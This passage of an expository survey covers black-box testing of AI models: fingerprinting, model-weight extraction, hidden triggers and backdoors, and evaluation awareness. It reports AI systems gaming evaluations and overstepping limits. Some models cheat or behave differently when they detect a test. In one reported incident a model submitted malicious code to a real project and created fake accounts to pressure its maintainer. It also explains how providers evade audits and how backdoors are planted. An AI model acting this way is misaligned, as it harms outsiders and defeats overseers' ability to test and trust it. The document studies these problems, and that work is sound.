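*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) identifies parts of the surrounding system in a similar way. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations slightly affects the result. A calculation whose exact answer is 1 came out as 0.99999994 on one type of Nvidia chip and 0.99999905 on another. Such differences occasionally change a word in the model's answer. The researchers built 30 systems from four inference engines, six programs for the attention step and three types of chip, and recorded how each system answered the same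 prompts.

At temperature zero, the method identified all three components from the answers every time, and for some models 113 prompts were enough. Each component produces its own pattern in the results, much like the codes that locate a single fault in a network. At higher temperatures, average accuracy fell to 76–80% for the engine and 46–71% for the attention program. The tester must know the model and system prompt and have a working copy of every possible combination, so the method can't be used on the private systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

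These experiments covered normal differences between healthy chips. A damaged chip can also miscalculate without reporting an error, a fault known as silent data corruption. If one server in a thousand has such a chip, detecting it by comparing the whole service's answers with a reference would take an enormous number of requests. The operator can instead send the same prompts to each server and compare the answers from machines with identical hardware and software, but an outside tester usually cannot choose which server responds.

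How many queries a tester needs also depends on how many of them respond to the property in question. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, study a tester who has a collection of models already labelled as having some property, such as training on sensitive data, and wants to classify a new one. Suppose the models differ along $r$ independent directions, and for each direction at most a share $\rho$ of the available queries gives no information. With enough labelled models,

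$$m = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\delta/2r)}{\ln \rho} \right\rceil$$

randomly chosen queries are enough for better-than-chance classification, except with probability at most $\delta$. For one direction and $\delta = 5\%$, the formula gives 6 queries if half are uninformative, 36 if 90% are, and 368 if 99% are. The number would be far larger for a fault that shows only on a rare trigger.

### How sensitive queries give themselves away

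The tests described so far rely on the provider treating test queries like any others. A dishonest provider could answer suspected tests with the original model and all other queries with a modified one, much as a compromised router can treat probes better than users' traffic. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) shows that the most efficient test queries are especially vulnerable to this evasion.

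They studied image classifiers that return only a label. A model's owner can check a provider with "fingerprints", images designed so that their labels change easily when someone alters the model. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen modification changes the label of image $x$, and let $\Delta$ be the average of $s$ over fingerprints minus its average over ordinary images. The provider can make its own modified copy and flag every query on which the copy disagrees with the original. The average of the share of fingerprints it flags and the share of ordinary images it leaves alone is then

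$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{fingerprint}}[s] + 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[s]\bigr) = \frac{1+\Delta}{2}.$$

A provider that guesses is right half the time, and any extra sensitivity improves its odds. For the most sensitive of the five fingerprinting methods tested, $\Delta$ was 0.423, which raises the success rate to 71%. Practical detectors did much better, because fingerprints also have other unusual features. When the provider knew which method the owner used, its detector found between 96% and 100% of fingerprints.

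The table shows how many queries the owner needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least ten changed labels, after the provider has answered every flagged query with the original model.

| Test queries | Provider's detector | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | Flags 1.2% of them by mistake | 221 |
| PublicCheck fingerprints | Trained on a different method, MiSentry | 66 |
| MiSentry fingerprints | Trained on MiSentry | 2,589 |
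| PublicCheck fingerprints | Trained on PublicCheck | 4,082 |
| SDBF fingerprints | Trained on SDBF | At least 708,000 |

The figure of 66 queries is the owner's best case. It applies only to PublicCheck, and it depends on a detector trained on MiSentry catching just 25% of PublicCheck's fingerprints. If the provider knows the method, all five kinds of fingerprint need at least ten times as many queries as ordinary images do.

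Hoque and colleagues then tried to design fingerprints that were harder to recognize. Their detector's success rate fell to 60%, but the successfully altered images were barely more sensitive than ordinary ones. After a modification, 7.2% of the altered images changed label, compared with 7.1% of ordinary ones, so the owner would need 216 queries instead of 221.

The experiments did not include language models, but the formula does not depend on the type of model. Near-tied prompts are useful because their answers change easily, but a stream of one-token requests at temperature zero would be conspicuous. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could recognize their probability tests and give consistent answers to them, though it would risk its reputation if caught. A tester can avoid this by using ordinary requests as probes, but must send more of them. For the image classifiers,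 221 ordinary images are as effective as about 50 unfiltered PublicCheck fingerprints.

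## Recovering a neural network's weights from its outputs

A tester can notice that a model has changed without knowing any of its weights. If the model's outputs also determined its weights, the tester could look for the altered weights directly. In this section, the hidden state is the full set of weights.

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its incoming weights, sums the products, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\rho(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The unit's outgoing weights set how much it contributes to each unit in the next layer.

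Suppose a tester knew the network's exact output for every possible input. Even that would not determine the weights completely.

### Changes that leave every output the same

A network with one input $x$ and two ReLU units can compute $4\rho(x) + 6\rho(x-1)$. Each row of the table describes a network with different weights but the same output for every $x$.

| Change | Function |
|---|---|
| None | $4\rho(x) + 6\rho(x-1)$ |
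| Reorder the units | $6\rho(x-1) + 4\rho(x)$ |
| Double the first unit's incoming weight and halve its outgoing weight | $2\rho(2x) + 6\rho(x-1)$ |
| Add a pair of units that cancel | $4\rho(x) + 6\rho(x-1) + 5\rho(x-3) - 5\rho(x-3)$ |
| Split the second unit in two | $4\rho(x) + 2\rho(x-1) + 4\rho(x-1)$ |

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and any bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. This is because doubling the unit's total input, for example, doubles its output. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights and biases, also leaves the outputs unchanged, and this holds for any kind of unit. A layer of eight units has 40,320 possible orders.

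Splitting a unit into two with the same incoming weights and bias creates the same problem as two links in series. As Fefferman and Markel note in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, the output depends only on the sum of the two units' outgoing weights. If a fault raises that sum from 6 to 7, no input can show which weight changed.

Networks with different numbers of layers can also agree everywhere. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

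$$\rho\bigl(1 - \rho(1-x)\bigr) = \rho(x) - \rho(x-1).$$

The left side passes the input through two units in succession, and the right side uses two units side by side. Both sides equal 0 when $x$ is negative, $x$ when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is greater than 1.

Reordering and scaling are possible in every ReLU network, so researchers call a network's weights identifiable if every other set of weights that gives the same function differs only in these two ways.

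### When the function determines the weights

The first uniqueness theorems concerned networks whose units use tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. Sussmann proved in 1992 that a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) has unique weights, except for reordering units and flipping signs, if no smaller network computes the same function. This condition rules out cancelling pairs and split units. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the sign of all of a unit's weights and its bias doesn't change the network's output.

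In *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, Fefferman (1994) extended the result to any number of layers and showed that the outputs also determine the number of layers and units. Fefferman and Markel list the assumptions: no weight or bias is zero, no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and the ratio of two weights leading from one unit into the next layer is not a fraction with a denominator below a certain limit.

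Weights drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy these conditions almost surely, but the weights of deployed models may not. If a model stores a layer's weights as 8-bit whole numbers times a shared scale, every ratio is a fraction with a denominator of at most 128, which is within the forbidden range. The theorem then does not apply, although the weights may still be unique.

The proof extends the output function of a network with one input to complex inputs, where tanh becomes infinite at an endless series of evenly spaced points. For a unit in the first layer, the spacing of these points gives the size of its weight, and their position then gives its bias, apart from signs. The second layer's points cluster around those of the first, the third layer's around those of the second, and so on, so counting the levels of clustering gives the number of layers. The argument requires the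 exact output function, so it does not provide a way to recover the weights from rounded measurements.

ReLU networks need a different argument because they compute piecewise linear functions. In the two-unit example, the slope is 0 below $x = 0$, 4 between 0 and 1, and 10 above 1. The bends show where each unit switches on, and the change in slope at each bend, 4 at the first and 6 at the second, is the product of that unit's incoming and outgoing weights. With more inputs, the bends become boundaries between linear regions, and how these boundaries meet can show which layer each unit belongs to.

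*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) proves that if two ReLU networks with the same layout agree throughout part of the input space, and a technical condition holds, their weights are the same up to reordering and scaling. The networks therefore agree on all other inputs too. A tester would want this kind of guarantee, but it requires agreement throughout a region, which is much more than agreement on a finite list of tests.

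In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) determine which layouts allow unique weights. If the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, some networks with that layout are identifiable and remain so after any small enough change to their weights. The largest number of independent changes that outputs can reveal is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one free scaling factor. Researchers calculate this number as the rank of a matrix that records how each output responds to each weight.

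However, not every network with such a layout is identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks in which no unit is redundant but some weights can vary without affecting any output, so removing redundant units is not enough to make the weights unique. Zhang and Bölcskei give a complete set of rules for converting one ReLU network into any other that computes the same function, apart from certain degenerate cases.

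Uniqueness also does not guarantee that similar functions have similar weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that the outputs of a sequence of networks can approach zero while any weights that produce those outputs grow without limit. Small measurement errors could then lead to large errors in the recovered weights.

These theorems do not cover whole language models, which also use attention, a step that weighs how relevant each token is to another. An attention layer's weights can be changed in more ways than a ReLU layer's without affecting the output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that the "query" and "key" weights affect the result only through their product, so applying an invertible matrix to one and undoing it in the other leaves the output unchanged. If the queries have 64 entries, each attention head has a matrix of this kind with 4,096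 entries, which can be chosen freely provided the matrix stays invertible.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) recounts a result that changes like these account for all the ambiguity in a single attention layer with several heads, except in a negligible set of cases. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) describes identifiability as an open problem for deep networks of such layers.

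### What researchers have recovered from queries

Model extraction, the attempt to copy a model by querying it, shows how much of this uniqueness can be used in practice. According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), a 2020 method recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters from about three million queries, but it worked only on networks with up to three layers. A 2024 method reached 1.2 million parameters in eight layers, but it recovered only the signs of the weights and required their absolute values to be known already.

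Without such help, Liu and colleagues then recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each. On 73% of the input space, their copy's output differed from the original's by at most 0.036%. Accuracy fell where the output depended on weights they had not recovered.

These results assume that the tester knows the network's layout, can enter any numbers, and receives complete outputs at 64-bit precision. They also leave out weights that never influence the output in the region the tester queries. A unit that stays off throughout that region causes no bend in the output, so its incoming weights could be almost anything.

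Less informative outputs leave more ambiguity about the weights. If an image classifier returns only a label, doubling every class's score or adding the same amount to each doesn't change the output. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026), copies of two small networks gave the same label as the original on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 new inputs. The extraction method had some access to the original's internals. When it no longer used the original's weights to work out the signs of the units, it got more of the signs wrong, but agreement on labels remained high. A good match on predictions is therefore weak evidence that the weights were recovered correctly.

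### How the outputs reveal a language model's width

Language models are far larger than these networks, and their inputs are words instead of arbitrary numbers. But their last layer is simple. Just before it chooses a token, the model has a list of $d$ numbers, its hidden state $\mathbf{h}$. The last layer turns this into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{h}.$$

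Here $d$ is the model's hidden width, usually in the thousands, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. The scores therefore cannot vary independently.

A toy model has width 2 and four tokens. Its first two scores are the two numbers in the hidden state, the third is their sum, and the fourth is the first number minus the second.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
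| 2 | (1, 3) | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
| 3 | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 0 |

A tester who sees only the scores finds that the third row is twice the first plus the second. Every further prompt adds another combination of the first two rows, so the rank of the collected scores stays at 2, the hidden width. In general, the rank cannot exceed $d$, and it equals $d$ if the prompts produce $d$ independent hidden states and $W$ has rank $d$. If the scores are rounded, the tester looks for a sharp drop in the singular values (the sizes of the independent directions) instead of an exact zero.

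In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method on OpenAI's models. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, and their widths (1,024 and 2,048). They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

The method counts the directions that a model's hidden states use, which can be fewer than the model's width. For GPT-2 Small, an open model with a width of 768, it returned 757. The unused directions don't add to the count, just as a link that no probe crosses adds nothing to the rank of a measurement matrix. A provider can also inflate the result by adding random noise in extra directions. In a test, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

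The last layer is identifiable only up to a change of coordinates. Multiplying $W$ by an invertible matrix and applying the inverse to every hidden state leaves all the scores the same. Most models scale the hidden state to a fixed length, so the hidden states lie on a sphere and the scores lie on an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid reduces the ambiguity to a rotation, which cannot be determined from the scores.

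However, the fit is impractical for large models because the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did the fit for a model of width 64. A width of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long.

Most providers now return only the probability of the token the model chose, and the 2024 method no longer works on them, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Ellis and colleagues instead sample many answers to unusual prompts until the same set of tokens has appeared for every prompt. Across 32 open models, their width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. Large models needed more than 200 billion tokens of queries.

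### Why recovery stops at the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go further, because the layers below are not linear. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that the obstacle is identifiability, because much about those layers cannot be determined from the scores.

Khilar's toy model has a hidden width of 64 and, below the last layer, a block of 32 tanh units. Each unit has 64 incoming weights, for a total of 2,048. But the signals that reach the block vary in only 8 of the 64 possible directions. The components of these weights in the other 56 directions are always multiplied by zero, so $32 \times 56 = 1{,}792$ of the 2,048 degrees of freedom have no effect on any output. When Khilar changed them by large amounts, the scores stayed the same to within rounding error.

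Even the number of units in the block is not identifiable. Adding two units with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights to the original 32 did not change any score.

The outputs do carry some information about the block. In a related test, the hidden states lay on a curved surface with only about 8 dimensions, but that surface spanned 40 directions, much as a one-dimensional circle spans a two-dimensional plane. The rank method would report an ordinary layer of width 40. The difference between 40 and 8 shows that something below the last layer transforms the signal nonlinearly.

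The toy model proves that large parts of a layer can be unidentifiable, but the 87.5% figure comes from choosing 8 directions out of 64. A real model that receives every kind of text may use far more of its directions. Khilar leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for realistic models. The argument also does not explain why nobody has recovered the part that affects the scores. Small ReLU networks have unidentifiable weights too, but Liu and colleagues recovered most of the rest.

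In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) measured this freedom in trained networks that recognize handwritten digits. They looked for changes to one layer's weights that would leave the outputs the same on all 10,000 training images they used. In the second and third hidden layers of ReLU networks, such changes made up 16% to 64% of the possible directions. Signals missing from the layer's input, the cause in Khilar's example, accounted for at most 7%.

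In the second hidden layer, most of the freedom came from units that were on for some images and off for others. In the third layer, they accounted for roughly a third to two-thirds. A change that alters a unit's total only on images where the unit is off has no effect if the change is too small to switch the unit on. These weights are free only with respect to the 10,000 images, because a different image might switch the unit on and make the change visible.

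### Which hidden differences are faults

If two sets of weights give the same output for every possible input, the difference between them doesn't currently affect the model's behaviour. For example, a tester loses nothing by failing to notice reordered units. But the difference may matter once someone modifies the model.

Suppose one copy of a ReLU unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and another has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. Both copies give the same output for every input, and for an input of 1 they output 1. We then fine-tune each copy on that input with one step of gradient descent towards an output of 2, using a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. The first copy's weights both become 1.1, and its output rises to 1.21. The second copy's weights become 2.05 and 0.7, and its output rises to 1.435.

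Compression can also make copies that behaved identically behave differently. If the incoming weight is 1,000 and the outgoing weight is 0.001, the unit still outputs 1. Rounding every weight to two decimal places changes the outgoing weight to zero, so the unit outputs 0, while a copy with two weights of 1 is unaffected. These examples show that such differences can appear, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. Still, an operator who tests a model and then compresses it should also test the compressed version.

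A difference that affects only untested inputs is still a fault, but the tests don't detect it. For example, adding the unit $5\rho(x - 100)$ to the two-unit network leaves the output unchanged for inputs up to 100 but adds 25 to it at $x = 105$.

However many inputs below 100 the tester tries, the results will match the original exactly.

The function computed by a network of tanh units cannot change in one place without changing almost everywhere, so the uniqueness theorems seem to guarantee more for these networks, but the change can be too small to detect. Adding $5(1 + \tanh(x - 100))$ changes the output at $x = 0$ by only about $10^{-86}$, which is lost to rounding in 64-bit arithmetic if the output is of ordinary size. At $x = 101$ it adds almost 9. The tester will find the fault in either network only by trying an input close to 100 or above it.

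## Faults that appear only on rare inputs or outside tests

The unit that switches on at 100 is a simple hidden fault with a trigger. A language model can have one too. It might write sound code for every ordinary request and insecure code whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase.

In a network, the results of a few probes can determine the results of many others. A star with 100 arms has 4,950 routes between its monitors, but 100 well-chosen probes determine every link's delay and so predict the total delay on the other 4,850 routes. This works because each total is the sum of two of the same 100 link delays. Language models have no known equivalent of these link delays. The answer to one prompt doesn't follow from the answers to others by any general rule, so each test shows only what the model does on that prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible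 prompts of 20 tokens.

Coverage of inputs therefore takes the place of the number of independent paths. Two models that agree on every tested input are observationally equivalent, even if they differ on other inputs. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the limits of black box evaluations*, gives two deliberately unrealistic examples. A look-up table that stores only the right answers to a test passes it without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Conversely, a model could detect the test's inputs and pass them to a harmless sub-model, while using a dangerous ability on all other inputs. According to the essay, test results support a claim about untested inputs only when combined with an assumption about how those inputs relate to the tested ones.

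### How many random tests find a trigger

The simplest assumption is that the tester draws inputs at random and that a share $\varepsilon$ of them contain the trigger. One test misses the trigger with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and $m$ independent tests all miss it with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \leq e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

To keep this probability below $\eta$, it is enough to run

$$m \geq \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

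tests. For a 95% chance of detection, $\eta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\eta)$ is almost exactly 3. A trigger in one input out of 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 tests. A 99% chance takes about 460,000.

Triggers quickly become rare when they combine several conditions. Suppose prompts vary in features such as language, topic and programming library, each with ten equally likely values, and a fault occurs only when some of these features have particular values.

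| Features that must match | Share of random tests with the trigger | Tests for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 299,572 |

If 10,000 random tests all pass, the same formula lets the tester be 95% confident that the trigger's share is below about $3/10{,}000$, or 0.03%. A service that answers 100 million similar requests a day could still get up to 30,000 of them wrong.

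These numbers assume that the fault appears every time the trigger occurs and that the tester recognizes it. If the model misbehaves on only a tenth of the inputs that contain the trigger, the test needs ten times as many inputs, or three million in the last case. Recognizing the fault can be even harder. A stray Thai character in an English answer is obvious, but a security hole in a long program may look like ordinary code.

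### When triggers are more common in use than in tests

A trigger that is rare in tests may be more common in deployment, which would make it matter more. Suppose a fault appears whenever a request contains a header that one large customer's software adds. The customer sends 1% of all requests, but the header occurs in only one in 100,000 tests.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the trigger's share of the tests and $\delta$ its share of deployed requests. The tester wants to estimate the model's risk, its average harm per deployed request. Consider two models. The safe one does no harm, so its risk is 0. The unsafe one gives the same answers except on the trigger, where it does harm $L$, so its risk is $\delta L$.

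With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of the $m$ tests contains the trigger. Both models then produce the same results, so the tester must give the same estimate $r$ for both. The errors are $|r - 0|$ for the safe model and $|r - \delta L|$ for the unsafe one. They add up to at least $\delta L$, because $r$ cannot be close to both ends of an interval of that length. The average of the two errors is therefore at least $\delta L/2$. Allowing for the chance that a test does hit the trigger, the expected error for at least one of the models is at least

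$$\frac{\delta L}{2}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

This is a standard two-point argument. A looser version of the same bound has $\delta L/4$ in place of $\delta L/2$.

In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001 and $\delta$ is 0.01. If $L$ is 1, the true risk is either 0 or 1%. After 10,000 tests, the tester still has about a 90% chance of having missed the trigger, so the expected error for one of the two models is at least 0.45 percentage points (0.23 with the looser constant). Guessing 0.5% without running any tests would give an error of 0.5 points, so 10,000 tests improve little on guessing. After 300,000 tests the bound falls to 0.025 points, because the tester has probably seen the fault.

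The calculation does not measure how likely the unsafe model is. If the tester has good reason to think such models are very rare, an estimate of zero will usually be right, but that reason must come from outside these tests.

### Choosing each test after seeing the last answer

Instead of drawing inputs at random, testers can follow up a strange answer with similar prompts or use another model to search for failures. This helps only if inputs that almost trigger the fault produce different outputs from inputs that come nowhere near it.

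In the worst case they don't. Suppose someone picks the trigger inputs by an independent random draw, so that each possible input is a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$. Until a test hits one, the unsafe model's answers are the same as the safe model's, and they contain no hint about where to look next. The tester will therefore ask the same $m$ questions that the safe model would have prompted. The chance that this list contains a trigger is at most $m\varepsilon$, however clever the method that produced it. If no more than half of deployed requests are among the tested inputs, the expected error for some model is at least

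$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1 - m\varepsilon).$$

The leading factor is now $\varepsilon$, whereas in the bound for random tests it is $\delta$. The random draw treats all inputs alike, so on average triggers are as common in deployed requests as in tests. When $\varepsilon$ is one in 100,000 and $L$ is 1, the bound is at most 0.00025 percentage points. The result shows that a hidden fault can be impossible to find efficiently, but not that an adaptive tester must overlook a large risk. In the example with the customer's header, a tester who thought to vary the headers would find the fault almost at once.

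### Triggers that only a key holder can produce

Cryptography can make a trigger common in deployment but practically impossible for a tester to find. The method uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret.

In a small example, each request contains a number $x$ and a tag $t$, and the model misbehaves when $t^3$ leaves the remainder $x$ after division by 55. Someone who knows that 55 is $5 \times 11$ can work out that raising $x$ to the 27th power reverses the cubing. For $x = 2$, $2^{27}$ leaves a remainder of 18, so the tag 18 triggers the misbehavior, since $18^3 = 5{,}832$ leaves a remainder of 2.

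A tester could try all 55 tags. If the divisor is instead a 600-digit product of two secret primes, no known method finds the tag for a given $x$ efficiently on an ordinary computer. Anyone who knows the primes can add the right tag to every deployed request, so $\delta$ is 1, while the chance of hitting a trigger in a random test is effectively zero. An efficient tester then does no better than guessing whether the model is safe.

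A tester who knows the rule can get around this result by choosing the tag first. Cubing 18 gives 2, so the pair (2, 18) triggers the fault on the first attempt. The result therefore holds only if the tester cannot compute the function, for example because the rule exists only inside the model.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that whoever trains a model can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in it, a trigger that lets them change the model's output at will. A digital signature is a tag that anyone with the public key can check but only the holder of the private key can produce. Even a tester who can query both the clean and the altered model cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ, and seeing examples of working triggers doesn't help the tester make new ones.

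These results depend on unproved but widely accepted assumptions about cryptography, and they describe deliberate sabotage. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a signature check by accident, and someone with the key has to sign the requests sent to the deployed model. Because of these results, a buyer who doesn't trust a model's supplier can't treat black-box testing as a guarantee. If developers are worried about their own model, cues that distinguish tests from real use are a more likely trigger than a signature.

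### When the test itself is the sign

An AI model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, much as a compromised router may spare probes. The sign could be an implausible company name, a tidy set of files or a tool that returns results too quickly. If every test contains such a sign and the fault appears only without it, $\varepsilon$ is zero and no number of tests will reveal the fault.

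Suppose a model chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid h, z)$, where $h$ is the conversation so far and $z$ is everything in the model's surroundings that is correlated with testing. Suppose also that two models have the same probabilities for every pair $(h, z)$ that occurs in tests, but different ones elsewhere. The probability of any test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the model's responses. Each factor is the same for both models, so their test transcripts have the same distribution. Good behaviour in tests therefore identifies only a class of models that behave well under test conditions, and repeating the tests does not narrow that class.

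This result follows almost directly from the assumption that two such models exist. The assumption doesn't require a model that can detect testing. In one simulation, agents cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe path during tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails. The other takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

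A language model can learn such a switch too. In one demonstration, fine-tuning taught Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, to output the label "refuse" when its system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when the prompt announced deployment. The model chose the intended label every time on new user requests with the original system prompts. An evaluator who used only the system prompt announcing an evaluation would have found that the model always refused.

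But the switch depended on the exact wording. When rephrased system prompts announced deployment, the model produced "comply" once in 1,440 attempts, "refuse" 501 times and neither label in the rest. When rephrased prompts announced an evaluation, it produced "refuse" 458 times in 1,440 attempts and never produced "comply". The demonstration therefore proves that such models can exist, but it provides little evidence about how a model might recognize an unannounced evaluation. The training also rewarded the switch directly, which no developer would do on purpose.

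Conversely, if tests and deployment look alike to a model, its behaviour in them must be alike too. If the best possible classifier, given everything the model receives, can tell tests from deployment with accuracy $q$ when both are equally common, the rate of any behaviour can differ between the two by at most $2q - 1$. If $q$ is 50%, the rates must be equal. If $q$ is 55%, a model that never misbehaves in tests misbehaves in at most 10% of deployed cases.

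This is the same relation that governed how easily a dishonest provider can spot fingerprint queries. A tester can use it to prove that a test is recognizable, by finding a classifier that succeeds, but can't use a classifier's failure to prove that the test is realistic, because the classifier may just be weak. A limit of 10% is also not very reassuring if the behaviour is sabotage.

### Evaluation awareness in the models of 2026

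Strictly, evaluation awareness means that a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. Most studies instead measure how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, or how well it identifies one when asked. Whether a model mentions a test does not reliably show whether it acts differently because of it.

By these measures, evaluation awareness is widespread. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from showing almost none to nearly matching American models within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributes the finding to a laboratory called Neo Research and lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. In one test, DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

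The most detailed evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, the model, which had described its targets as simulated, submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

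Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how common this is (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts at the task, and the researchers recorded whether the model went on to attack outsiders. The table shows how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task, and the main reason they gave in their written reasoning when they stopped before doing so.

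| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
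| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows are an example of observational equivalence. Both models delivered nothing, so a tester who counted only completed attacks could not tell them apart. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties or expected to, and it might go further where an attack is easier. The written reasoning works as an extra monitor here, although it may not reflect what determined the model's choice.

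The test may overstate how often a model would attack real people if the model treats its targets as simulated, and may understate it if the model treats the scenario as a test of its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models did so in fewer than 10%.

Mythos 5's output mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, but its answers identified one 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards what the evaluation was for. Both rates were much higher for the later Claude models, which also attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and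 AISI disagree over whether training or awareness of being tested explains the drop.

If better training and greater awareness arrived in the same releases, comparing releases gives only their combined effect, as with two links that always appear together. Running the same challenges more times won't separate the two effects. A tester has to vary either training or awareness while holding the other fixed.

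One way to measure whether a model's behaviour depends on signs of a test is to change only those signs and keep the model and task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that offers a tempting shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line might also have reminded the model to follow the rules. Even so, the experiment measures dependence on signs of a test, which counting suspicious remarks does not do.

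cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar complaint about the company's own reporting. Anthropic inspected the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during audits and found that an apparent recognition of a test had shaped some choice in 43% of transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found almost no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

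Asking a model what it would do does not reliably show what it will do. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, using simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still continued the attack in every run with all 16 edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped the attack in all but three of 25 runs.

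Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they described the attack as harmful to real people. In network tomography terms, a question and a task are packets with different headers, and a component can pass one while dropping the other.

### Inferring a capability from finitely many tasks

The same problem arises for claims about ability, since a statement such as "this model can add" covers far more sums than anyone will test. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when a finite set of tests can support such a statement. Their answer for average performance differs sharply from their answer for guarantees.

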